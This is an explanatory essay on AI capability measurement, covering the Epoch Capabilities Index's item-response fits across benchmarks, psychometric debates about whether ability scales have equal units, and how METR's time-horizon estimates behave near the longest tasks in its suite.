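If a system scores 95% on one benchmark and 40% on a harder one, the second score is usually more informative about its ability. Combining the scores requires knowing how much harder the second benchmark is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates the relative difficulty of 38 benchmarks at once from existing scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) continues this method, and Epoch AI updates it as new results arrive.

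### A whole benchmark as one item

The method applies the two-parameter model to whole benchmarks instead of single questions:

score = 1/(1 + exp(−α(C − D))).

C is a system's capability, the counterpart of θ. D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is its slope, which is low if the questions vary widely in difficulty. Ho and colleagues used average scores because many benchmarks don't publish results for individual questions.

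The dataset covered 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks. It had scores for 1,324 of the 6,802 possible pairs of a model and a benchmark, about a fifth. It excluded any model with three or fewer scores.

The fit starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. A least-squares program then adjusts them all to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty on large estimates. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the full quantity for an earlier version of the index:

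Σ(predicted − observed)² + 0.1/(M + 2B − 2) × (ΣC² + ΣD² + Σα²),

where M is the number of models and B the number of benchmarks. The penalty acts like a weak normal prior, so even a model with perfect scores on every benchmark would get a finite capability.

The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as on any item response scale. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reading, to 0 and its slope to 1, so one unit of capability is one logit on WinoGrande. GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65 on this scale, so their expected WinoGrande accuracies are 83% and 93%. The ECI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Multiplying a difference in ECI points by a benchmark's slope converts it into logits on that benchmark.

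### Shared systems as links

Two benchmarks can share a scale only if some systems took both, or if a chain of other benchmarks connects them. In the data behind an earlier fit, Epoch AI lists five models with scores on both GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems. The five scored between 82% and 92% on GSM8K and between 1% and 7% on OTIS Mock AIME. GPT-4, for example, scored 92% and 1%.

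Those results clearly show that the competition problems are harder, but they are weak evidence of how much harder. All five models score high on one benchmark and near the bottom on the other, where a large difference in capability changes the score only slightly. Most of the information about the difference in difficulty has to come from benchmarks of intermediate difficulty.

Benchmarks on a common scale can together separate systems that tie on one of them. GPT-5 mini at its high reasoning setting and GPT-5 at its medium setting both scored 87% on OTIS Mock AIME, but GPT-5 mini's ECI was 144.1 and GPT-5's was 150.0. On FrontierMath, a much harder set of math problems, GPT-5 mini scored 20% and GPT-5 scored 25%. Their scores on other benchmarks also affected their ECIs.

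### What a score near the ceiling contributes

In a least-squares fit, a score's influence on a system's estimated capability is proportional to [αp(1 − p)]². A score of 95% therefore has about 1/28 of the influence of a 50% score on a benchmark with the same slope, so the estimate depends mostly on the system's scores on harder benchmarks.

A benchmark's slope determines how much capability a few percentage points near the ceiling represent. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two equally difficult benchmarks. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21 per ECI point, and WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08. Going from 95% to 99% takes about 8 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 21 on WeirdML, which is more than the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5.

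A benchmark's curve also turns a score into an estimate of capability with an error bar. If scores scatter around the curve with standard deviation s, the standard error of the capability estimate at score p is about s/(αp(1 − p)). For FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of that benchmark, a simple calculation gives an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75 for a score of 50%, and 176 ± 4 for a score of 95%. These figures imply a slope α of about 0.20 and a scatter s of about 4 percentage points. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives ECIs of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 4-point error at a score of 95% could reverse the order of any two of these models.

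The ±4 is approximate. The calculation treats the benchmark's difficulty, slope and scatter as known, which makes the error bar too narrow. It also assumes the same scatter at every score. Real scores scatter less near 0 and 100%, so this assumption makes the error bar too wide near the ceiling.

Epoch AI has since replaced least squares with a Bayesian fit that no longer assumes constant scatter. The standard deviation is now proportional to √(p(1 − p)), so it is largest at 50%. The error at 95% on FrontierMath Tier 4 would be about 1.7 points instead of 4, and a 95% score would have about a fifth of the influence of a 50% score, up from 1/28.

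Giving high scores more weight makes the index more sensitive to faulty questions, because its curve still approaches 100%. Suppose that 5% of a benchmark's questions are broken and that a very strong system solves all the others, so it scores 95%. If the scatter is 10 points everywhere, this score is only 1.1 times as likely under a capability that predicts 95% as under one that predicts 99.9%. If the scatter is 10 points at 50% and shrinks toward the ceiling, as in the new fit, the ratio is about 56. The fit can partly compensate by giving that benchmark a lower slope or more scatter, but it may also underestimate the strong system.

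A logistic curve may be the wrong shape near the ceiling even for a benchmark without faults. Like the PROX formula, it overstates the gap between 95% and 99% when question difficulties follow a bell curve, and it can greatly understate the gap when a few questions are far harder than the rest. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line, cut off at 0 and 100%. It explained 86.8% of the variance in scores, compared with 86.4% for the logistic curve, and did about as well in cross-validation. On the logistic curve, going from 95% to 99% takes ten times as much additional capability as going from 50% to 54%, while on the straight line it takes the same amount. So the logistic curve's good overall fit doesn't show how far apart two systems near the ceiling of the same benchmark are.

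### When the hard benchmarks are too hard

The top of the scale depends on benchmarks that few systems do well on, and scores near zero are as hard to interpret as scores near the ceiling. A score of 2% puts a system 3.9 logits below the benchmark's difficulty. That is about 19 ECI points if the benchmark's slope is as steep as ARC-AGI's and about 49 if it is as shallow as WeirdML's. Until some systems score well, it is hard to tell from the data which slope is right.

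Ho and colleagues found that most scores on the newest benchmarks lay on this flat lower part of the curve. They think the fit somewhat overestimates how difficult these benchmarks are. The difficulty estimates also had much wider error bars than those for the other benchmarks. If a benchmark's estimated difficulty is too high, the first system to do well on it will look more capable than it is, at least until its score and later ones correct the estimate.

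Such corrections also change other systems' ECI values, because the ECI fits all the data jointly. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a model's value may shift slightly even if its own scores have not changed. Claude Fable 5.1 had an ECI of 164 in Lee's comparison and 166 in Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. New scores for Fable 5.1 or a refit with other models' results could explain the 2-point difference. That difference is as large as the gaps between the leading models.

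Epoch AI called its index "saturation-proof" when it launched it in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. That is true of the scale, which has no maximum and can take in new benchmarks as old ones saturate. The precision of the index still depends on having benchmarks on which the best systems score somewhere in the middle. Epoch AI's inclusion rule reflects this by requiring at least four of a model's scores to lie between 10% and 90%. A model that qualifies keeps its other scores too, but a model with only twenty scores of 97% would not get an ECI.

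### Unequal weights and unequal tests

When each benchmark counts as one item, the weight given to its questions depends on how they are grouped. MMLU, a general-knowledge test, has about 16,000 questions but contributes one score per model. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without adding any answers. The Bayesian fit estimates a separate scatter for each benchmark, so it gives noisy benchmarks less weight. But it still treats the two halves as independent evidence, even if a model does unexpectedly well on both for the same reason. Fitting individual answers would avoid this arbitrary weighting but exclude benchmarks that publish only averages.

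The scores are not fully comparable. Epoch AI ran some benchmarks itself with a consistent setup, but other scores came from leaderboards and developers, who may have used different prompts, tools or amounts of computation. When a model had several scores from different settings, Ho and colleagues took the highest, which favors models that people tested more often. Epoch AI lists infrastructure for "apples-to-apples" comparisons as future work.

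Developers can also choose which scores to publish, or train with particular benchmarks in mind. Ho and colleagues tested for this by estimating capabilities separately from recent benchmarks on which major developers had reported scores and from others on which they had not. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the first group, about a ninth of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large, so the difference was not statistically significant. With only 19 benchmarks, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

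### More than one kind of ability

A hard math benchmark can help place a system that has saturated a coding benchmark only if math and coding ability rise together, which they do to a large extent. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks in a set of 17. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis to look for what a single number leaves out. This method finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores that account for the most variance. The first component captured about half the variance and gave positive weight to every benchmark listed, so it resembles general capability. The second was only just larger than the components found in random data. It gave positive weight to benchmarks on which a system operates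 a computer or completes office tasks, and negative weight to video, visual physics and very hard math. It was named "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it, while OpenAI's GPT-5 scored lowest.

The analysis used scores from the five most similar models to fill in missing ones, which may have made the benchmarks look more alike than they are. But Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in the errors of their one-number fit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images.

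A dominant first component could mean that one underlying ability improves performance on many tasks, or that developers are working on many separate skills at once. Past scores look much the same in both cases. The difference matters if a developer stops working on one skill. If the second explanation is right, progress on hard benchmarks in other fields would then be little evidence of progress in that skill. Epoch AI regards Claudiness as weak evidence for the second explanation.

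Epoch AI also calculates separate indices for math, software engineering and cybersecurity. For math and software engineering, it keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general fit and re-estimates each model's capability from its scores in that field alone. GPT-6 Astra has a general ECI of 166, but scores 170 in math and 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 leads with 167. These indices show which models are relatively strong in a field, but not which field is improving faster, because the method scales them all to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

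### People on the same scale

ECI values have no meaning on their own, so researchers have tried to add human reference points. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab used published human scores to add groups of people to the Rosetta data as if they were models. It kept the 30 benchmarks, mostly technical and scientific, on which humans and AI systems find roughly the same things difficult.

| Human group | Capability | When the best AI models passed it |
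|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | Late 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | Early 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | Not in this data |
| Top performer | 4.53 | Not in this data |

GPT-5 scored 2.81 in the same fit, above the typical domain expert. But most human groups had only two to four scores. The estimate for top performers rests on two scores of 90%, one from the best GeoBench player and one from a math olympiad gold medalist. The medalist's score was for math problems of all levels, but the fit used it for the hardest level. Because both scores are so high, a small change in either would move the estimate a lot.

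When the Lab put the other eight benchmarks back, average humans scored above domain experts. The data for average humans came mostly from common-sense tests, which people find easy and AI systems have found hard. Epoch AI notes that difficulty on its scale means difficulty for AI systems. A single scale cannot also represent difficulty for people, so average humans got a lot of credit for passing those tests, while experts, who had mostly taken hard science tests, got no such credit.

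A Bayesian model with four abilities, fitted to human and AI scores in 2026, can join harder benchmarks to saturated ones. Each benchmark has a weight for each ability, and strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. It predicted withheld scores much better than a model with a single ability did. The four abilities turned out to correspond to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long practical tasks, and older question-answering tests. By late August, the best AI systems were above every human group in science, while on abstract puzzles they were probably above average humans but still below experts.

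The estimates of four abilities are much less certain than the estimate of a single ability, because the data contained only 6% of the possible scores. Without further assumptions, repeated runs produced different sets of abilities. The results agreed only under the assumptions that experts are at least as good as average humans at everything and that newer models in a family tend to be better than older ones. Even then, four of ten runs placed the human groups differently and ranked the best AI systems lower than average humans on abstract puzzles.

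On the older question-answering tests, human groups appeared ahead of every AI system. The eight benchmarks that most clearly define this ability were close to saturation by mid-2024, with most scores around 90%, and nobody had run them on newer frontier models. The estimates for those models therefore came from the assumption about model families instead of test results.

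## Is one unit of ability the same size everywhere on the scale?

Scores of 95% and 99% on equally difficult items are 1.65 logits apart, about the same distance as scores of 30% and 70%. A good statistical fit isn't enough to show that the two pairs of systems with these scores differ equally in ability, because the size of a step on the ability scale depends partly on the data and partly on the curve that the statistician chose.

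### Orders, intervals and ratios

An ordinal scale, such as finishing places in a race, only puts things in order. The runner-up may be a second or an hour behind the winner. On an interval scale, equal differences represent equal amounts wherever they lie, but the zero is arbitrary. A rise from 10°C to 20°C is as large as one from 20°C to 30°C, yet 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. A ratio scale, such as length or temperature in kelvins, also has a true zero, so "twice as much" is meaningful.

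We only need to rank two AI systems to say that one is more capable than the other. To say that progress sped up last year, we need an interval scale, where a unit is the same size everywhere. To say that one system is twice as capable as another, we need a ratio scale, which also has a true zero. Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, criticizes people for looking for slopes and inflection points in plots of benchmark scores when most such scores have no natural units.

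Log-odds form an interval scale, because adding one logit multiplies the odds by the same factor everywhere. The dispute is over whether equal steps in log-odds are equal steps in ability.

### The curve sets the spacing

Suppose three systems pass one item with probabilities of 50%, 95% and 99%. Birnbaum (1968), in *Some Latent Trait Models*, points out that a statistician can assign them any three ability values in the right order and then draw the item's curve through those points. The shape of a single item's curve is therefore part of how the scale is defined rather than an empirical finding about it.

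The same freedom exists on a whole test. Take any increasing function g and relabel each ability θ as φ = g(θ). If each item's curve P(θ) is replaced by

P*(φ) = P(g⁻¹(φ)),

every system keeps exactly the same chance of passing every item, so no set of answers can favor one labeling over the other. With g(θ) = e^θ, for example, abilities of 0, 1 and 2 become 1, 2.7 and 7.4, and equal steps turn into growing ones.

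The choice of curve matters most near the ceiling. On a normal curve, 95% and 99% are 0.68 standard deviations apart. Comparing this gap with the one on a logistic curve requires a common unit, so the table below gives every curve the same slope at 50%. The last two curves are lopsided.

| Curve for equally difficult items | 50% to 54% | 95% to 99% | 99% to 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.16 | 1.65 | 2.31 |
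| Normal | 0.16 | 1.09 | 1.22 |
| 1 − exp(−eˣ), which nears 100% quickly | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| exp(−e⁻ˣ), which nears 100% slowly | 0.16 | 2.26 | 3.20 |

All four curves agree in the middle, but the gap in ability between scores of 95% and 99% varies almost fourfold from curve to curve. It is seldom possible to tell from the answers which curve is right. Birnbaum cites a proof that the logistic and normal curves, suitably scaled, never differ by as much as one percentage point. That difference still matters near the ceiling, because where the scaled logistic curve gives 99%, the normal curve gives 99.7%, which is about a third as many failures.

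The choice of scale isn't completely free, though. Birnbaum notes that once one item's curve has fixed the scale, the curves of all the other items are matters of fact. The data can therefore contradict the assumption that all items share one shape and differ only in difficulty. Suppose two systems score 50% and 88% on a set of hard items, and the weaker one scores 95% on a set of easy items. The stronger system should score 99.3% on the easy items if every item follows a logistic curve, or 99.8% if every item follows a normal curve. An evaluator would need more than 1,000 easy items to tell these apart reliably, even with exact knowledge of the other three rates. A clear result would still only identify the scale on which the items share a shape. That scale is convenient, but its steps may not be equal amounts of ability.

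### The dispute among psychometricians

Lord (1975), in *The 'ability' scale in item characteristic curve theory*, examined six sets of test data and found that harder items tended to have higher discrimination. Lord considered this unpleasant and removed it by stretching the ability scale. Ballou (2009), in *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement*, gives the new scale as proportional to

−0.27 + 1.1694θ + 0.2252θ² + 0.0286θ³.

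On this scale, the step from θ = 2 to θ = 3 is twice as large as the step from 0 to 1. The model fits the data exactly as well as before, and Lord saw "no firm basis" for preferring the old scale.

Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, doubts that abilities have intervals to measure. Michell argues that psychometricians assume abilities are quantities without testing this, and hardly notice the assumption. One of Michell's arguments is that if better testing conditions removed all the noise from people's answers, each person would pass every item up to some difficulty and fail every harder one. Such data would rank people and items but contain no information about the distances between them. Michell finds it paradoxical that more precise observation should destroy the measurement.

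The size of a logit depends on how erratically AI systems perform on tasks near the limit of their ability. If every system became half as erratic, but the tasks each could do at least half the time stayed the same, all the gaps between systems would double in logits.

To test for quantity, Michell would compare an abler person's chance on a harder item with a weaker person's chance on an easier one, since only these comparisons depend on distances. The best-known condition is double cancellation. Suppose system X is at least as likely to pass item 2 as Y is to pass item 1, and Y is at least as likely to pass item 3 as Z is to pass item 2. In symbols,

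θ_X − b₂ ≥ θ_Y − b₁ and θ_Y − b₃ ≥ θ_Z − b₂.

Adding these inequalities cancels θ_Y and b₂ and leaves θ_X − b₃ ≥ θ_Z − b₁, so X must be at least as likely to pass item 3 as Z is to pass item 1. If it isn't, no scale exists on which success depends only on ability minus difficulty. Ballou warns that school data have little power to detect such violations because each pupil gives few answers. An AI system can attempt the same question hundreds of times, so this test should be more practical for AI than it has been for people.

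Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, argued that an earlier version of Michell's charge is largely irrelevant to item response models. According to Michell, they think that checking a model's fit also tests the assumption that ability is a quantity. Michell replies that test developers discard badly fitting items until the rest fit, so a good fit is weak evidence for the assumption. But Michell would drop the charge against anyone who openly treated the assumption as provisional.

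Rasch's followers argue that if all items discriminate equally, one unit of ability adds the same amount to the log-odds of success on every item. *The Rasch Model for Test Construction and Person Measurement* defines a person's ability as the log-odds of success on items of the kind chosen as the scale's zero point. Some followers also hold that only the Rasch model puts ability on an interval scale. Ballou thinks the two-parameter model can do so too under extra conditions, but doubts that real tests meet either model's conditions exactly. Discrimination varies tenfold within safety benchmarks, which suggests that AI benchmarks can be far from meeting the Rasch model's conditions.

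Even when the conditions hold, two sound interval scales can give different relative sizes for the same gains. Ballou imagines a factory whose managers know only how much each worker produces on each machine. A measurement theorist assigns values to the workers and machines so that adding them puts the outputs in the right order, and reports the workers' values as their productivity. An engineer with a stopwatch finds that output is the share of time the worker spends working multiplied by the share of time the machine is running, and uses the worker's share as the measure of productivity. The theorist's measure is the logarithm of the engineer's. A worker who goes from working 10% of the time to 20% has improved as much as one who goes from 40% to 80% on the theorist's scale, but only a quarter as much on the engineer's. Neither expert has made a mistake, so the managers have to decide which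 property they care about.

A model that Mokken published in 1971 orders people and items but does not measure the distances between them. As Michell describes it, each item's curve must rise with ability and the curves of different items must not cross, but they can otherwise have any shape. Under this model, scores of 95% for system A and 99% for system B would support the conclusion that B is more able, subject to sampling error, but would not show by how much.

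### School tests joined across grades

Psychometricians ran into this problem when they joined tests for different school grades into one scale, much as the ECI joins benchmarks. In 1981 results from an American test series, reproduced by Ballou, average reading scores rose by 91 points between first and second grade but by only 5 between eleventh and twelfth. In arithmetic, the gains were 186 points and zero, and the standard deviation fell from 158 points in first grade to 20 in twelfth. Either pupils almost stop learning in the later grades and become nearly equal at arithmetic, or the scale compresses differences in ability at the top.

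Errors in joining the tests can't be the whole explanation. The Northwest Evaluation Association draws questions for all grades from a single bank, and the average reading gain on its tests still falls from 14.7 points between second and third grade to 1.9 between eighth and ninth.

Ballou asked 108 faculty members and graduate students which of two pupils has to learn more mathematics to go from answering two of seven questions to answering all seven. One pupil's questions cover basic addition and subtraction, and the other's cover topics such as fractions and algebra. The two amounts are equal on the scale behind these questions, but only 15 respondents agreed. Another 47 chose the pupil with the harder questions, 13 chose the other pupil, and 33 thought the answer was indeterminate.

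Stretching a scale even slightly can change conclusions about who gained more. Ballou adjusted one state's math scale so that the median pupil gained the same amount every year, using a curve that was nearly a straight line. For pupils at the 10th and 90th percentiles to keep their rank between second and third grade, the higher-scoring pupil had to gain 0.95 times as much as the lower-scoring one on the original scale, and 7.9 times as much on the adjusted scale.

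### Does AI capability have a good y-axis?

In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) applies Michell's challenge to AI, arguing that capability has "no good y-axis", meaning no vertical scale on which each unit is the same amount of improvement. If so, a graph cannot show whether AI is improving steadily or exponentially.

Lewis starts with the choice of curve but considers it a fairly minor problem for the ECI, whose values correlate at about 0.97 with the models' ranks. That correlation shows that the released models are spread fairly evenly along the scale, but not that the spacing is right. As Lewis points out, rank would be a terrible measure of progress, because a developer could gain 100 places by releasing 100 small upgrades, or one place by releasing only the last. Still, Lewis is probably right that the curve matters less for the ECI than the table of four curves suggests, because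 the index depends mostly on benchmarks with middling scores. The curve matters much more when comparing two systems near the ceiling of a single test.

The essay next argues that benchmarks evolve along with the models. Researchers design new benchmarks to separate the current models, so a steady rise in the index could reflect how they build benchmarks as well as how fast AI improves. Suppose three successive systems score 50%, 73% and 88% on an old benchmark, and the last two score 12% and 50% on a new one. The two steps are one logit each on the old benchmark, but the second step is two logits on the new one. A fit that assumes logistic curves keeps the steps equal by giving the new benchmark twice the slope. The five scores would also fit if both benchmarks had the same slope, the second step were twice as large as the first, and the old benchmark's curve flattened early because it has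 few hard questions.

Lewis accepts that item response models can separate changes in models from changes in benchmarks, but only by assuming that every benchmark's curve has the same shape apart from shifting and stretching. Results on individual questions would show whether the old benchmark had too few hard questions, but estimating the difficulty of those questions would still require an assumption about the shape of each question's curve. Lewis also attributes an apparent acceleration in 2024 to the changing mix of benchmarks.

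The essay's strongest argument would apply even to benchmarks that satisfied the Rasch model perfectly. Their units would be log-odds of answering benchmark questions correctly, and we still wouldn't know how those units relate to skill at mathematics or programming, except that more of one tends to mean more of the other. Lewis compares this to football, where sprint speed has a true ratio scale and faster players tend to be better, but a player who runs 10% faster is not 10% better at football.

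Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. In one sense this is true by construction, since either rise multiplies the predicted odds of success by about 8 on ARC-AGI and by about 2.2 on WeirdML, which has a shallower slope. Lewis disputes that the two rises are equally impressive in any further sense, and the fit can't settle that question. Epoch AI adds that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points.

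### Conclusions that survive any stretching

Transforming the ability scale with an increasing function never changes which of two systems is more able, so it also never changes whether a new system has passed a reference system. If C is more able than B and B is more able than A, the gap from A to C also stays larger than the gap from A to B. Lewis agrees that orderings mostly survive. They can still be unreliable if a benchmark mixes several abilities, whatever units are used.

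Predicted scores also stay the same when the scale is relabeled, because relabeling doesn't change any chance of success. Epoch AI suggests interpreting an ECI value by the scores it predicts on particular benchmarks, such as GSM8K or FrontierMath. This gives the value a concrete meaning without claiming that units are equal across the scale.

### Anchors outside the test

Early thermometers had a similar problem. Mercury and alcohol don't expand quite the same way, so scales based on them disagree. Physicists could calibrate against fixed points such as freezing and boiling, and eventually they had a theory of heat. Lewis thinks AI has few such anchors, but researchers have tried two.

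One is the time that tasks take people. Ho and colleagues took models that had both an estimated capability, C, and a time horizon from METR, itself the product of a logistic fit. They fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models and kept the rest for validation. The fit had an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 single benchmarks that had enough data. The resulting formula is

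time horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58),

so the time horizon doubles with every 0.19 units of capability. That is about 4.5 ECI points, close to the 5 points that Epoch AI gives as a rough guide.

This is good evidence that the two measures rise together, and it gives an abstract number a practical interpretation. It is much weaker evidence that the relation is linear. If y = x² and x is spread evenly between 1 and 2, the slope doubles from one end to the other, yet a straight line fitted to the points still has an R² of 0.99.

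The fit also doesn't settle whether ability is proportional to the time horizon or to its logarithm, which is the same problem as with the factory. Lewis argues against using the time horizon directly. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. Measured in minutes, that upgrade was a larger advance than all progress up to and including Opus 4.5, which Lewis finds implausible. On a logarithmic scale, it was 1.3 doublings. Lewis also suggests that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with how difficult it is for them. If so, the exponential growth in time horizons partly reflects how human completion times grow with difficulty, and the logarithm is the more natural measure of ability. But someone who wants to know how long a task they can delegate has good reason to prefer minutes.

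The other anchor is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is a true ratio scale and owes nothing to any benchmark. Ho and colleagues model capability within a family of similarly trained models as

C = k ln F + b,

where F is training compute and b reflects the quality of the algorithms. Equal steps in capability then correspond to equal multiples of compute. They estimated k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, with four models in each, and got 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12. At k = 0.20, one unit of capability takes roughly 150 times as much compute. At k = 0.12, it takes roughly 4,000 times as much.

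A unit of capability therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of compute, even before allowing for better algorithms, and four models per family are too few to rule out a curved relation. Compute also measures what it takes to produce an ability, which may have little to do with how valuable the ability is. Ballou considered anchoring school test scores to either kind of measure: the teaching needed to produce a gain, or later outcomes such as earnings. Each outcome would probably imply a different spacing of the same scores.

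The size of an improvement in AI already seems to depend on how it is measured. Lewis considers economic measures the least bad option because people care about them directly. By Lewis's account, time horizons, which measure ability by the length of tasks, rose about fivefold during 2025 and 2026, from about one hour to about five. Over the same period, METR's estimates of AI's effect on software engineers' productivity went from a moderate loss (−20%) to a moderate gain (+20%, with many caveats).

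## What happened to time-horizon estimates when the tasks ran out?

Time horizons express ability in human working time, which makes them a useful reference point for more abstract scales such as the ECI. But a time horizon is estimated from a test, and every test has a longest task. In 2026 the best AI systems approached the upper limit of the test used by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems.

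### Human time in place of difficulty

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI system's 50% time horizon as the task length at which a fitted curve puts the system's chance of success at 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, and the AI system usually works several times faster.

METR gives the curve in a sensitivity analysis from March 2026:

P(success) = σ(β(ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

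Here t is the task's length, h is the system's time horizon, and β is the slope. This is the two-parameter model in other notation, with ln h in place of ability θ, ln t in place of difficulty b, and β in place of discrimination a.

Statisticians normally estimate a task's difficulty from the answers of many systems, but METR sets it equal to the logarithm of the time a human takes to complete the task. METR can therefore fit each system's curve separately, so adding a new system doesn't change the estimates for old ones. The slope also varies by system instead of by task, so the curves of two systems can cross.

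At a success rate of 80%, the log-odds are ln 4, so the 80% time horizon is h/4^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β is how much the log-odds fall for each unit increase in the natural log of task length. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6. Doubling the length of a task therefore lowers the system's log-odds of success by 0.6 × ln 2, or about 0.4.

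The current test suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, ranging in length from about a second to 30 hours. METR paid professionals to attempt most of the tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid human times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

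METR calculates its error bars with the bootstrap, resampling the families of related tasks, the tasks within each family, and the attempts at each task. This shows how much the estimate depends on which tasks happen to be in the suite, but no resample can contain a task longer than 30 hours.

### Intervals that run past the longest task

The table shows how METR's estimates developed. Rows marked "first" give the original figures, and the others give the values in METR's data file in October 2026, as listed in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

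| System | 50% time horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, first | 4.8 | 1.8–20.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 | 2.7–10.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, first | 14.5 | 6–98 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 | 5.3–60.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 | 3.9–11.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 | 8.5–55.1 |

Error bars on time-horizon estimates had historically been about a factor of two in each direction, but the first upper limit for Opus 4.5 was more than four times the estimate. In a January 2026 note for METR, one of the method's main researchers wrote that the true value could as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5.

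Later that month, METR moved to its current suite, which has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. The switch helped narrow the interval for Opus 4.5. It also changed the estimates for the same models. According to METR's release notes, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%.

By February, METR was describing the expanded suite as "nearly saturated" in a progress report. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had predicted in January that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take that estimate literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and their lengths are more often guesses.

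In May, METR added Mythos Preview and a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. Only five of the 228 tasks take people that long. Five independent tasks, each with a 50% chance of success, provide 1.25 units of information about a system's ability in logits, which gives a standard error of 0.9 logits. For Mythos Preview, which has a slope of about 0.8, that error corresponds to a factor of three in time. The shorter tasks also contribute information, but only through the assumed shape of the curve.

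The upper limits for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview are far above 30 hours, so they depend entirely on the shape of the fitted curve. At a slope of 0.6, Opus 4.6 would still pass 37% of 30-hour tasks, so the suite contains no tasks that, according to the curve, the model would be very unlikely to pass.

How the systems rank also depends on the success rate used to define the horizon. Gemini 3.1 Pro has about half the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6, but its 80% horizon is longer, at 90 minutes compared with 70.

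### How passing more tasks can lower the estimate

In the March analysis, METR replaced all Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes. This strictly improved the system's record, but its estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to just over two hours.

The 50% and 80% horizons determine the whole curve, so readers can compare the two fits at any task length. The table uses 2.1 hours for the second fit's 80% horizon.

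| Task length | Chance of success, actual results | Chance of success, short failures removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98.0% | 99.8% |
| 15 minutes | 90.9% | 96.8% |
| 2 hours | 74% | 81% |
| 5.5 hours | 61% | 61% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 43% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 24% |

A failure on a one-minute task has a probability of 2% under the flatter curve and 0.25% under the steeper one, so each such failure favors the flatter curve by a factor of about eight. A few failures on trivial tasks are enough to flatten the whole curve, because one slope has to describe both ends. The two curves meet at about 5.5 hours. Beyond that point the flatter one is higher, so it falls to 50% at a longer task length. Many tasks longer than 12 hours could keep the curve lower at that end, but the suite has very few. Removing the short failures substantially changed the estimate only for Opus 4.6, the system whose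 horizon was then closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks.

Turning a failure into a success can lower METR's estimated time horizon, h, because METR estimates the slope from the same results. If the slope were fixed, the change would always raise h. Similarly, an extra success can never lower the estimated ability in an item response model with known item parameters.

A mistake in METR's software had the same effect as the failures on short tasks. Until March 3, 2026, the fit included a penalty on large values of β, which made every curve too flat. A strong system passes most of the suite, so flattening its curve moves the 50% point to a longer task length, among the longest tasks or beyond them. The 50% point moves to a shorter length for a weak system, which fails most of the suite. Removing the penalty lowered the estimated horizons of recent systems by up to 20%, and the estimate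 for Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to 11 hours 59 minutes.

METR then tried other curves. One levels off at 99.5% to allow for slips. Others approach 100% more slowly than the logistic curve or are constrained only to fall as tasks get longer. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable alternatives differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon. Most gave a lower 50% horizon than the standard method.

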